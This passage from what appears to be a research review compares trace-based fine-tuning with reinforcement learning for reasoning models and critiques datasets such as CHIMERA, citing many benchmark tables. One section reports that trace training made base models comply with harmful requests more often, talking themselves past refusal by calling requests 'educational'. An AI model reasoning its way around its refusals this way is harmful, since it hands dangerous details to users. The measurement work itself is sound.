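| Traces and solutions | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 |
| Solutions only | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 |
| Human solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 |
| Countdown traces | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 |

The student trained on solutions alone had the same problems and correct answers, and as much practice in stating an answer. It gained 4.2 points on GPQA. Adding the traces gave another 15.0 points, or three standard errors. This is the strongest evidence so far that the exploratory part of a trace helps with science, since the same comparison in the audit gave only 7.2 points, well within the noise. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on broad knowledge, the solutions alone produced more than half of the gain.

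The human solutions made the student worse at almost everything. The GPQA loss could be chance, but the 17-point loss on LiveCodeBench is too large to be. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions. That is plausible, but the human solutions are also shorter and less like the model's own in style, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of quality. The result does help explain why the LIMO team's NuminaMath student did so badly, and why studies that used such data concluded that SFT does not generalise.

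### What a number game can teach

In Countdown, the player combines three or four given numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 8 and 25 and the target is 49, adding all three gives 36, which is too small. Multiplying 25 by 3 and subtracting 8 gives 67, which is too large. Multiplying 3 by 8 and adding 25 gives 49. A trace for such a puzzle consists of guesses, checks and fresh starts, and uses only elementary arithmetic.

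Countdown is the cleanest test of whether a procedure transfers, because the traces contain almost nothing else that could help. Twenty thousand Countdown traces include no science, no multiple-choice questions and no text that could have leaked from GPQA, whereas even an ordinary mathematics dataset includes algebra, unit conversions and the kinds of equations found in physics questions. If training on Countdown traces raises a student's science score, the student must have learned something general, such as trying alternatives, checking results or continuing until it has an answer.

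The student's GPQA score rose by 8.9 points from the higher estimate of the base score and 11.2 from the lower, or about two standard errors, so the cleanest design produced only moderately strong evidence. The score was 4.7 points higher than that of the student trained on tidy mathematics solutions, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence for a gain on MATH500 is much stronger, at 13.7 points or about six standard errors. The student also improved on LiveCodeBench.

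Training on Countdown traces raised the GPQA score about half as much as training on mathematics traces. The ten-point difference could be due to mathematical content that is useful in science, or to Countdown problems being simpler and requiring a narrower range of strategies. Training on Countdown lowered the IFEval score from 64.2% to 61.3%.

### Correct traces that teach less

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that more search in a trace was not better. They collected about 500,000 mathematics problems and two sets of correct traces, one by a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and one by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. From each of four base models, they trained one student on each set.

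The students trained on gpt-oss traces did better in every case than those trained on R1 traces. Across five mathematics tests, their average advantage was about 5 points for three Qwen models and 21 for Llama 3.1 8B. More training and a higher limit on response length did not close the gap. The result was surprising because the students predicted R1's traces much more accurately during training. Those traces contain more routine tokens that are easy to predict, which lowers the average loss without teaching much about the difficult decisions.

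The team used another language model to label each step of the traces. In R1's traces, 33% of steps proposed a new idea and 62% developed the current one, compared with 23% and 75% for gpt-oss. R1 often proposed several ideas in a row without pursuing any of them, and the students trained on its traces did the same. When they deleted a random tenth of the steps and retrained the students, the gpt-oss students became clearly worse and the R1 students hardly changed, which suggests that many of R1's steps were unnecessary.

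They then removed the 20% of R1's traces with the highest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". The average score of the Qwen3-8B student rose from 57.4% to 59.4%. Removing the longest 20% instead lowered the average to 54.5%, so length was not the problem. LIMO-v2's selection program had done nearly the opposite, rewarding tentative words such as "perhaps" with up to a quarter of a solution's score.

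All five of these tests are in mathematics, so the study does not show that focused traces also transfer better to science. When Ren and colleagues replaced their Qwen3-32B traces with R1 traces for the same problems, the GPQA score fell from 63.3% to 57.9% for the 14-billion-parameter student but rose from 48.5% to 55.0% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

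### Model size and prior ability

To measure the effect of the base model, Ren and colleagues trained InternLM2.5-20B, an older model from the Shanghai laboratory, and four sizes of Qwen3 with the same data and schedule. The table gives GPQA Diamond scores and, in the last column, the average length of a GPQA response after training on full traces.

| Base model | Before (%) | Traces and solutions (%) | Solutions only (%) | Countdown traces (%) | Response length (tokens) |
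|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.3 | 9.4 | 27.1 | 18.7 | 28,200 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.6 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 18,800 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 41.6 | 14,000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1 | 63.3 | 48.3 | 53.0 | 9,000 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 20.9 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 25.3 | 15,800 |

Three of the base models scored below 25%, the level of guessing, so they improved partly by learning to give a usable answer. The 4-billion-parameter model is the clearest example. Its score rose by more than 23 points, but it reached the same level whether it was trained on full traces, tidy solutions or a number game, most likely because all three taught it to state an answer.

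The students trained on solutions alone are therefore a better baseline than the untrained models. Compared with that baseline, adding the traces lowered scores by 17.7 points at 1.7 billion parameters, made no difference at 4 billion, and raised scores by 3.4 points at 8 billion and 15.0 at 14 billion. Larger models therefore benefited more from the exploratory text. However, the gap between the two largest Qwen models depends on the teacher, because with R1's traces they finished only three points apart.

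The smallest model imitated the form of checking without using it to verify answers, as small students had in *Through the Valley*. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space. The largest model checked each candidate once, confirmed the result by another method and answered. On eleven long training traces, the largest model most often predicted the text better than the smallest at words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark changes in the direction of the reasoning. The smallest model could follow the local calculations but was worse at predicting when to reconsider.

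InternLM2.5-20B has the most parameters of any model in the table, but Countdown traces helped it little. After training on them, it scored 25.3% on GPQA, the level of guessing, and its MATH500 score rose only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by 13 points, but from a low base that probably included many unusable answers. Ren and colleagues explain that Countdown supplies a procedure but no knowledge. Trying another approach or checking a result helps only if the model has learned other approaches and what the result should satisfy. Full mathematics traces, which also supply content, raised InternLM's MATH500 score to 80.3%.

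The results for other models support this explanation. The table shows MATH500 scores before and after training on Countdown, ordered by starting score.

| Base model | Before (%) | After Countdown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.7 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 91.5 |

The two models that started below 60% gained nothing, and the four that started higher gained 11 to 18 points. Starting ability predicts the result better than size does, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM model did not. A Qwen model wrote the traces, which might have made them easier for other Qwen models to learn from, but that can't fully explain the result because Qwen3-1.7B did not improve either.

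Contamination could produce a similar pattern, because larger Qwen base models have memorised more of MATH500. If Countdown training makes memorised answers easier to retrieve, it would help the larger models most.

### A matched comparison with reinforcement learning

Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, the RL method in the audit, on the same mathematics problems. They used the same batch size, response length limit and number of updates as for SFT. They tried two versions of the reward, one that gave extra credit for correct formatting only if the answer was right and one that gave it regardless of the answer.

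SFT did much better than RL in mathematics and science. It scored 63.3% on GPQA, compared with 51.2% and 49.3% for the two RL students, and 66.0% on AIME24, compared with 19.7% and 17.0%. Results on instruction following and truthfulness were mixed.

This reverses the audit's ranking, but the RL students seem to have been poorly trained. Huan and colleagues' RL student, trained from the same base model, had scored 55.7% on AIME24 and 57.7% on GPQA. Ren and colleagues warn that they did not match total computation or the amount of generated text, and that GRPO is sensitive to reward design. GRPO can also lead to "entropy collapse", in which a model's attempts become so alike that it has little to learn from comparing them. The SFT students also had a stronger teacher.

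*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* examines the effect of the training data more directly. It compares models trained by SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses to mathematics questions with models trained by RL on the same questions, and measures transfer on twelve tests outside mathematics, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. According to Ren and colleagues, the paper shows that the source and composition of the SFT data can substantially change the gap between the two methods.

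### Weaker refusals of harmful requests

Training on the traces that improved science scores also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested this with HEx-PHI, a set of 300 such requests in ten categories, including weapons, fraud and cyberattacks. GPT-4.1 graded each response from 1 to 5, and a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a successful attack.

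| Qwen3-14B student | Successful attacks (%) | Responses with self-rationalisation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Solutions only | 23.3 | 31.0 |
| Traces and solutions | 53.7 | 67.3 |

Both students were given the same harmless mathematics problems. The 30-point difference between them is about eight standard errors, so the traces almost certainly caused it. The rate of successful attacks also rose with Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B. However, all three models had only been pretrained, and a model that had already been through safety training might respond differently.

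The last column gives the share of responses in which the model reasoned its way to complying. The base model often gave a short refusal. After training on traces, the model would begin with a warning, decide that the request could be "for educational purposes", and then provide the harmful details with a few caveats. The researchers identified these responses by searching for set phrases, so the percentages are approximate. During training on traces, the share of these responses closely tracked the share of successful attacks (a correlation of 0.98), though this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

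Ren and colleagues suspect that this is the same transfer that helps with science. Long traces train a model to try another approach when its first one fails, and the model may then treat its own tendency not to answer as an obstacle to work around.

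## CHIMERA and synthetic data across eight subjects, 2026

CHIMERA is a dataset of 9,225 problems with long reasoning traces in mathematics, computer science, chemistry, physics, biology, literature, history and linguistics. Language models wrote both the problems and the solutions. Zhu, Feng and colleagues, mostly at the University of Virginia and Apple, published it in March 2026 and revised their paper in October. They argue that most open reasoning datasets concentrate on mathematics and programming, and that models trained on them often struggle in other sciences.

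The large GPQA gains that Ren and colleagues obtained from mathematics traces count against that view. Zhu and colleagues used CHIMERA to test it more directly, training one student model on all eight subjects and another on mathematics alone. Training on mathematics alone produced most of the gain on GPQA Diamond.

### How the models built the dataset

OpenAI's GPT-5 first listed topics within each subject, such as "battery chemistry and solid electrolytes" or "stylometry and authorship attribution". The team removed duplicates, leaving 1,179 topics. They then instructed GPT-5 to write doctoral-level, self-contained problems on each topic, each with a single answer that is easy to check. GPT-5 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, reviewed every problem, so GPT-5 was checking its own work. The team kept a problem only if both models judged it clear and its answer correct.

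GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so the team used an open model from Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, as the teacher. A language model compared the final answer of each trace with GPT-5's answer. The team used problems with matching traces for SFT. The others could still be used for RL, which needs only the answer.

Mathematics makes up 48.3% of the problems, followed by computer science, chemistry and physics. The solutions average 11,121 words and total about 103 million, while all of s1K has 4.7 million tokens. The calls to commercial models cost about $2,000, not counting the computation for the teacher's traces and for training.

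### A chemistry problem from the dataset

In one published example, a reaction takes place in a mixture of two "green" solvents, GVL and 2-MeTHF. The task is to find the proportion of GVL, *x*, that minimises the solvent's carbon emissions while 99% of the starting material still reacts within an hour. The problem includes a formula and numbers for each relevant quantity: reaction speed, viscosity, solubility, density and emissions.

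Without the time limit, emissions would be lowest at about 64% GVL, but the reaction would be too slow. To reach 99% in 3,600 seconds, the rate constant *k* must be at least ln(100)/3600, or 0.00128 per second. Putting the given numbers into the formula for reaction speed yields

$$\ln\frac{k}{0.0001} = 4.251x - 0.945$$

The left side must be at least 2.549, so *x* must be at least 0.822. Emissions rise as the share of GVL increases beyond 64%, so the best mixture has the smallest share that is fast enough, which is 82.2%. It causes emissions equivalent to about 0.47 kg of carbon dioxide per mole of product.

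Solving this takes algebra and some calculus but almost no knowledge of chemistry. The other published examples are similar. In the history problem, the solver derives the range of gold prices at which traders can't profit from melting coins and minting new ones. The literature problem involves matching library records with a similarity score, and the biology problem involves deriving a noise filter for electron-microscope images. The instruction for GPT-5 to write problems with easily checked answers probably favoured calculations and proofs. If the examples are typical, CHIMERA's problems are more mathematical than their subject labels suggest.

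### Results with a model that could already reason

The main student was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained to reason at length. Before any training on CHIMERA, it scored 65.8% on GPQA Diamond, six points above the best score of the original s1, which has eight times as many parameters. Many base models in earlier studies gained points simply by learning to finish a response or state an answer in the right form, but this model had little left to learn about either.

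Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned the student model on the traces with correct answers. They then applied RL for one epoch, with eight attempts per problem and o4-mini as the judge of each answer. The RL stage reused the fine-tuning problems and added some that the teacher had failed but the fine-tuned student could sometimes solve. The table shows the two stages separately. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

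| Test | Before (%) | After SFT (%) | After SFT and RL (%) | 95% interval for the total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 65.8 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 0.6 to 7.1 |
| HLE, text-only | 7.3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| AIME24 | 81.6 | 86.5 | 86.9 | 2.1 to 7.9 |
| AIME25 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 80.7 | −3.1 to 1.7 |
| AIME26 | 80.8 | 80.3 | 82.7 | −4.3 to 8.1 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 59.2 | 63.1 | 65.7 | 2.1 to 12.0 |
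| HMMT, November 2025 | 57.3 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 1.5 to 18.9 |

SFT accounts for 3.0 of the 4.3 points gained on GPQA and for the whole gain on HLE. The significance tests cover only the student trained with both stages. An interval of the same width around the 3.0-point gain from SFT alone would just include zero.

Five of the seven total gains pass the usual significance threshold of *p* = 0.05, but running seven tests raises the odds that at least one passes by luck. The strict Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.007. The gains on HLE and AIME24 still pass, but the GPQA gain (*p* = 0.022) does not.

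HLE therefore provides the strongest evidence of improvement outside the usual mathematics competitions. The gain amounts to about 37 of its 2,158 text-only questions. But 45% of those questions are mathematics, and the overall score doesn't show which subjects improved.

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that their small student approaches or matches much larger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 71.5% on GPQA and 8.5% on HLE. Most of the student's performance comes from Alibaba's earlier training, since it was within six points of R1 on GPQA before training on CHIMERA. Even after both stages, it scored 11 points lower than its teacher on GPQA and got about half its teacher's score on HLE.

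### Several attempts at each question

With eight attempts per question, the model's GPQA score (pass@8) rose from 81.5% to 90.7% after training, a larger gain than with a single attempt. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained model finds a wider range of valid solutions.

The GPQA figures can't support that interpretation, because random guessing among four options would already give a pass@8 of 90.0%. The original model scored lower because it often repeated the same wrong option, so training may have raised pass@8 partly by making the wrong answers more varied. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of models that improve through self-training, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves for this reason.

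HLE is better suited to the purpose because most of its questions require an exact short answer. On HLE, pass@1 rose by 1.7 points and pass@8 rose by 4.5 points to 24.0%, both relative gains of about 23%. The relative gain did not shrink with more attempts, so the student seems to reach some answers that the original model rarely or never found.

### Mathematics alone against all eight subjects

To measure the value of subject breadth, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on mathematics data only.

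| SFT data | GPQA Diamond (%) | HLE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 7.3 |
| Mathematics only | 68.1 | 8.1 |
| All eight subjects | 68.8 | 9.0 |

On GPQA, mathematics alone produced 2.3 points of the 3.0-point gain. The other seven subjects added 0.7 points, or between one and two questions, which is far too little to distinguish from chance. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) counts 93 chemistry, 86 physics and 19 biology questions in the test. If training on chemistry and physics problems were much better preparation than mathematics, this test should have shown it.

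Breadth added 0.9 points on HLE, or about 19 questions, slightly more than mathematics alone had added. If the interval for this difference is as wide as the one for the total HLE gain, it runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.6 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference. That interval would not account for variation between training runs. HLE covers over a hundred subjects, including some humanities, so it can show more of the benefits of a broad dataset than GPQA can.

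The result also depends on how the team matched the two runs. The paper states that both had the same SFT setup and compute budget. CHIMERA has about 4,500 mathematics problems, less than half of the total. With equal compute and traces of similar length, the mathematics student would have seen each of its problems about twice as often. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repetition can raise scores considerably, so this design could understate the value of breadth. If the team instead matched the number of epochs, the mathematics student had about half as much training, and the design could overstate the value of breadth.

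With equal computation, the experiment tests whether a developer should use a fixed amount of training on one subject or on several. It doesn't measure the effect of adding science to the full mathematics training. If most of CHIMERA's science problems resemble the one about solvents, it also doesn't test the value of teaching scientific facts.

### OpenThoughts problems with new traces

Zhu and colleagues also compared CHIMERA with problems from an existing dataset, OpenThoughts-114k. When they fine-tuned the same student on the full dataset, its GPQA score fell from 65.8% to 41.9%, a loss of almost five standard errors. When they instead used a subset the same size as CHIMERA, with new traces, the score rose to 67.1%.

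The same 114,000 traces had raised an ordinary Qwen chat model's GPQA score by about 12 points in OpenThoughts' own tests, but they harmed a model that could already reason. One likely reason is that DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the original traces, is no longer stronger than the student in every subject. R1 scores 70.0% on AIME25, while the student scored 81.0% before the fine-tuning. But R1 is still ahead on GPQA, so a weak teacher can't fully explain the student's 24-point loss there.

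A mismatch in style between teacher and student may be another cause. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a student, Qwen3-8B, also a reasoning model, on 80,000 programming examples written by a larger teacher, gpt-oss-120b. The student's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 55.1% to 41.3%, and its GPQA score fell from 60.2% to 55.8%. Training on the student's own traces with the teacher's final answers left the GPQA score almost unchanged, at 60.4%, while training on the teacher's traces with the student's answers lowered it to 54.3%. Each GPQA loss is within the noise, but the score fell with all three datasets that contained the teacher's traces.

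To remove the mismatch, Huang and colleagues had the two models take turns within each trace. The student wrote connecting phrases such as "okay, let's see", and the teacher wrote the technical steps. After training on these mixed traces, the student scored 62.9% on LiveCodeBench and 59.3% on GPQA. It had learned from the teacher's programming with little or no loss in science, so the teacher's phrasing seems to have caused much of the earlier harm.

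*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) supports the general point with a much larger comparison. It paired eleven teachers with five students, using the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and the results varied widely between pairs. All its tests were in mathematics. R1's traces have a particular drawback, since Li and colleagues found that students copy R1's habit of jumping between ideas.

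CHIMERA's teacher belongs to the same family and release as its student, so its traces probably suited the student well. The solutions in OpenScience, an Nvidia dataset of about 316,000 multiple-choice questions, also came from a large model in that family, Qwen3, but fine-tuning on them lowered the student's GPQA score to 53.5% and its AIME24 score from 81.6% to 61.7%. Zhu and colleagues suspect the multiple-choice format, which lets a model eliminate options instead of working out an answer. The solutions are also much shorter than CHIMERA's, at about 1,300 words, and may have taught the student to stop reasoning too soon.

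The comparison between CHIMERA and the OpenThoughts subset is also complicated because the scores listed for CHIMERA are those of the student that had both SFT and RL, as the separate results on TianHongZXY's page *CHIMERA-4B-SFT* confirm. CHIMERA's apparent lead in this comparison is 3.0 points on GPQA and an average of 2.5 points across the seven tests.

The paper states that the team trained on both sets in the same way, but it doesn't mention RL on the OpenThoughts subset. The comparison is fair if the OpenThoughts student also had RL. If it had only SFT, it should be compared with the SFT-only version of CHIMERA, which leads by 1.7 points on GPQA and about 1.3 on average. The GPQA lead amounts to three or four questions, which is well within the noise.

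In either case, new problems made far less difference than switching from the full OpenThoughts dataset to the smaller one with new traces, which raised the GPQA score by 25 points. That switch changed both the traces and the number of examples, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But CHIMERA's problems were not necessary for a gain, because older problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, also raised the student's average score.

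### Results with other base models

The October version adds SFT results for two more models. Qwen3.5-4B is a newer and stronger model of the same size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is one of the student models that DeepSeek trained on its 800,000 examples. The last column gives the average change on the three AIME and two HMMT tests.

| Base model | GPQA before (%) | GPQA after (%) | HLE before (%) | HLE after (%) | Change in mathematics (points) |
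|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 7.3 | 9.0 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 76.2 | 79.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.0 | 49.5 | not tested | not tested | +7.1 |

The models' gains in mathematics did not match their gains in science. The Llama-based model improved on all five mathematics tests but answered only one more GPQA question correctly (0.5 points), even though CHIMERA contains chemistry, physics and biology and the model had the most room to improve. Qwen3.5-4B gained 3.5 points on GPQA but hardly improved in mathematics. GPQA has only 198 questions, too few to establish that the two models' gains on it differ.

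The HLE results are a greater problem for the claim that CHIMERA improves reasoning across subjects. The gain on HLE was the most significant result for the original student, but Qwen3.5-4B's score fell slightly. A stronger model may have less to learn from these problems, or the gain may depend on how well the traces match a particular student.

### Limits of the contamination check

Zhu and colleagues checked whether CHIMERA contains questions from GPQA Diamond or HLE by comparing runs of consecutive words. For a training question *t* and a test question *s*, they counted the distinct eight-word runs that both contain and divided by the number that appear in either:

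$$J(t,s) = \frac{|G(t) \cap G(s)|}{|G(t) \cup G(s)|}$$

Here *G* is the set of eight-word sequences in a question. The check takes the highest value for each training question and averages these over the dataset. The average was 0 for GPQA and 0.0000079 for HLE. A single exact copy among the 9,225 problems would have added 1/9,225, or 0.00011, to the average, so the check rules out any exact copies.

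Like s1K's filter, this check can miss paraphrases, which Fan and colleagues used a language model to find in other science datasets. Both GPQA and HLE were public before GPT-5's release, so GPT-5 may have learned some of their questions and could reproduce their substance in new words. The results don't show that it did, but a search like Fan and colleagues' would be a stronger test.

### Errors that passed the model judges

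In two of the eight examples printed in the paper's appendix, the statement to be proved is false, although both GPT-5 and o4-mini had to approve each problem. The linguistics example describes a procedure for turning a diagram of which words depend on which into a tree that keeps the words in order. The procedure fails whenever a word has two dependents to its left. In "the big dog", both "the" and "big" depend on "dog". The procedure attaches "the" to "dog" first and then places "big" in front, which yields "big the dog". The teacher's trace nevertheless describes the word order as correct and the proof as complete.

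The mathematics example asks for bounds on how many numbers up to *x* have no small prime factors and leave a given remainder when divided by *q*. Its trace is labeled correct, but the formula starts from too many candidates. For odd numbers, where *q* is 2, it counts all *x* whole numbers instead of half of them. At one end of the range the problem allows, this makes the supposed lower bound about 1.6 times the true count. The printed trace also opens with part of a solution to an unrelated problem about random processes, perhaps because of a mistake in preparing the paper.

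The physics example has a correct reference answer but a wrong trace. The problem requires adding two interaction energies between atoms, expressed as frequencies. The trace makes one a thousand times too large and arrives at about 78,985 hertz instead of −37.8. SFT used only traces whose answers matched the reference, so the filter should have excluded this one. Even the chemistry problem has a small error. Its reference answer of 0.82123 is just below the true minimum of 0.82185, which leaves the reaction slightly too slow.

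Eight examples are too few to estimate an error rate for the whole dataset. Several earlier studies also found that traces with wrong answers did little harm in SFT. Errors could matter more in RL, where a wrong reference answer rewards the model for reaching the wrong result. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out a large human review and that model judges can share the blind spots of the models that wrote the problems.

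Two models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked CHIMERA's problems against others for clarity, soundness and depth. Each comparison included one human-written HLE problem, one problem by GPT-5 and one by Gemini 3 Pro, with 3 points for the best and 1 for the worst. The HLE problems averaged 1.14 points from o4-mini and 1.30 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5's problems averaged 2.67 and 2.53.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the synthetic problems are comparable in quality to the human ones, but the scores are too lopsided to be convincing evidence. An average of 1.14 means that o4-mini ranked the HLE problem last at least 86% of the time, even though experts had written and reviewed those problems. The judges may have preferred the longer, more explicit style of a language model. o4-mini had also already approved GPT-5's problems when it helped filter the dataset.

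The team's measure of difficulty has a similar weakness. Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter student agreed with the reference answer on 37.5% of CHIMERA's problems, compared with 76% to 88% for four other synthetic datasets. Zhu and colleagues attribute the low figure to harder problems, which give the student more to learn. Difficulty is probably the main reason, but a correct solution also counts as a failure when the reference answer is wrong.

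## Training in one science and testing in another, 2026

CHIMERA mixed eight subjects, so experiments with it could not show whether training in one science helps with another. In 2026, researchers ran several direct tests of this by training models in one field and testing them in others. The tests covered quantum field theory, writing research hypotheses and using scientific software. Most of the gains outside the training field were small. In quantum field theory, these gains came almost entirely from RL, with very little from fine-tuning on a teacher's traces.

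### Synthetic problems in quantum field theory

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (April 2026, revised October), Woodward, Gao and colleagues compared SFT and RL on problems in quantum field theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles and their interactions. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

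Google's Gemini models wrote the problems from a fixed list of topics. The team kept a problem only if it passed a quality review by language models and GPT-5 could reach the same answer. This left 2,589 training problems, divided into Easy, Medium and Hard sets, plus 80 test problems for each set.

Answers in this field are usually formulas, and two correct formulas can look different, so the student had to write its result as a short Python function. A program ran this function and a reference function on several inputs, usually five, and accepted the answer if the outputs agreed to within a millionth.

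One Medium problem concerns the photon propagator, a table of numbers that describes how a photon travels. Its form depends on the "gauge", a choice of convention that doesn't affect physical predictions. In Feynman gauge the propagator is proportional to the metric *g*, and in Landau gauge physicists subtract the part that points along the photon's momentum *k*. The task is to multiply each version by itself, sum over all components and give the ratio in *d* dimensions:

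$$R(d) = \frac{g_{\mu\nu}\,g^{\mu\nu}}{\left(g_{\mu\nu} - \frac{k_\mu k_\nu}{k^2}\right)\left(g^{\mu\nu} - \frac{k^\mu k^\nu}{k^2}\right)} = \frac{d}{d-1}$$

The numerator is *d* and the denominator is *d* − 1, so the ratio in four dimensions is 4/3. Like s1's question about a quantum oscillator, this one mostly requires algebra.

For SFT, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote 3,761 correct traces for 900 of the Easy problems. The student trained on each trace five times, or about 19,000 traces counting repeats. For RL, the student made 32 attempts at each Easy problem it was given, or about 280,000 attempts over 2,200 updates.

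### Gains on problems that people wrote

The team tested both students on the synthetic problems and on three sets of human-written problems. The first set came from textbooks, exercise books and university courses in quantum field theory. The second came from papers in many areas of physics on the preprint site arXiv. Gemini adapted both so that a program could check the answers. The third was TPBench, a private test of theoretical physics. The table gives the average score over repeated attempts.

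| Test | Problems | Before (%) | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Easy | 80 | 39.4 | 58.4 | 54.1 |
| Synthetic, Medium | 80 | 26.7 | 45.4 | 43.2 |
| Synthetic, Hard | 80 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Textbooks and courses | 480 | 8.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| arXiv papers | 333 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| TPBench | 57 | 25.7 | 29.0 | 31.4 |

SFT raised the Easy score by 19 points but the textbook score by only 1.3, even though the textbook problems cover the same subject. It helped mostly on problems that resembled its training data. RL gained less than SFT on the Easy and Medium problems, but it gained 5.6 to 5.9 points on each of the human-written sets.

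The paper's error margins cover the variation between attempts but not the uncertainty from the choice of problems. On the textbook problems, RL's 4.3-point lead over SFT is at least two standard errors by a cautious estimate. Its 5.5-point lead on the arXiv problems is at least 1.7 standard errors. Its 2.4-point lead on TPBench amounts to between one and two problems and could easily be chance.

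Memorised textbook solutions probably don't explain RL's gains, because the gains were just as large on TPBench, whose problems are not public. But some of the similar gains across all three sets could come from more reliable programming, since every test required a working Python function and RL rewarded the student only when its function ran and gave the right outputs.

The comparison may also understate what SFT can do. Students fine-tuned on traces for the Medium problems, or for all three levels together, did better on the human-written tests than the one fine-tuned on Easy traces, but Woodward and colleagues did not train an RL student on those larger sets. SFT scores also depended on the teacher. Traces from two larger and stronger teachers raised the Easy score to only 47% and 50%, compared with 58% for traces from Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose style seems to have been closest to the student's.

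Like the mathematics audit of July 2025, this result favours RL outside the training data, but RL had far more text to learn from in both studies. The RL run also used much more compute. It took 640 processor-hours, while the SFT run took 5 plus a share of the 144 hours needed to generate traces from all three teachers.

### Other areas of physics

The arXiv problems carry subject labels, so they show how far the training carried over within physics.

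| Area | Problems | Before (%) | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-energy theory | 92 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
| Particle phenomenology | 22 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 18.4 |
| General relativity | 78 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 33.2 |
| Quantum physics | 38 | 25.8 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Mathematical physics | 26 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 19.9 |
| Classical physics | 25 | 19.6 | 18.4 | 24.2 |
| Other | 52 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 23.1 |

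RL raised the score in all seven areas, by 4 to 9 points, while SFT changed it by between −1.6 and +2.5. No single area has enough problems for its result to be convincing. In classical physics, which has the least in common with quantum field theory, the gain is about one problem. The consistency across areas is better evidence, though better programming skill would also raise every score. None of these tests covers chemistry or biology.

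The starting model mattered more than the training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, CHIMERA's main student, scored 35.4% on the arXiv problems and 20.5% on the textbook problems without any training on this dataset, beating the larger RL-trained student by 10 and 6 points. Woodward and colleagues also tried RL on this model but had difficulty improving it. They suspect that Alibaba had already optimised it so thoroughly that further specialisation would make it worse at something else.

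### Training on a single topic

In a smaller experiment, the team used RL on 35 Medium problems about fermions (the particles that make up matter) and spinors (the mathematical objects that describe them). They used LoRA, which trains only added parameters, because full training was unstable with so few problems.

On nine unseen Medium problems from the same topic, the score rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. With five attempts per problem, that is a rise from 4 correct attempts to 9. On Easy problems from the topic, the score rose from 14.5% to 25.5%, while the share solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 54.5%. The paper reports 65 of these Easy problems, but no whole number of problems out of 65 gives 54.5%. All three percentages fit 11 problems, which would mean a rise from 8 correct attempts to 14.

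On problems from the rest of quantum field theory, the score fell slightly, from 39.5% to 39.2% on the Easy set and from 27.6% to 26.1% on the Medium set. The training did not help with neighbouring topics or clearly harm them. The gains within the topic are too small to be certain, especially since the team chose the best-performing version of the model from several points in the run. Training on 35 problems from one topic gave no sign of a general improvement in physics, whereas training on a thousand problems from many topics did.

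### Which mistakes became rarer

To find out what had changed, Woodward and colleagues took the 20 Easy test problems on which performance improved most under each method. A language model shortened each wrong attempt to its main steps, compared those steps with the reference solution and sorted the errors into four types.

A factual error might be a wrong claim about the square of a standard matrix. A mathematical error might be expanding (2*x* − 1)² as *x*² − 2*x* + 1. The other types were faulty logic and mistakes in turning a correct formula into code.

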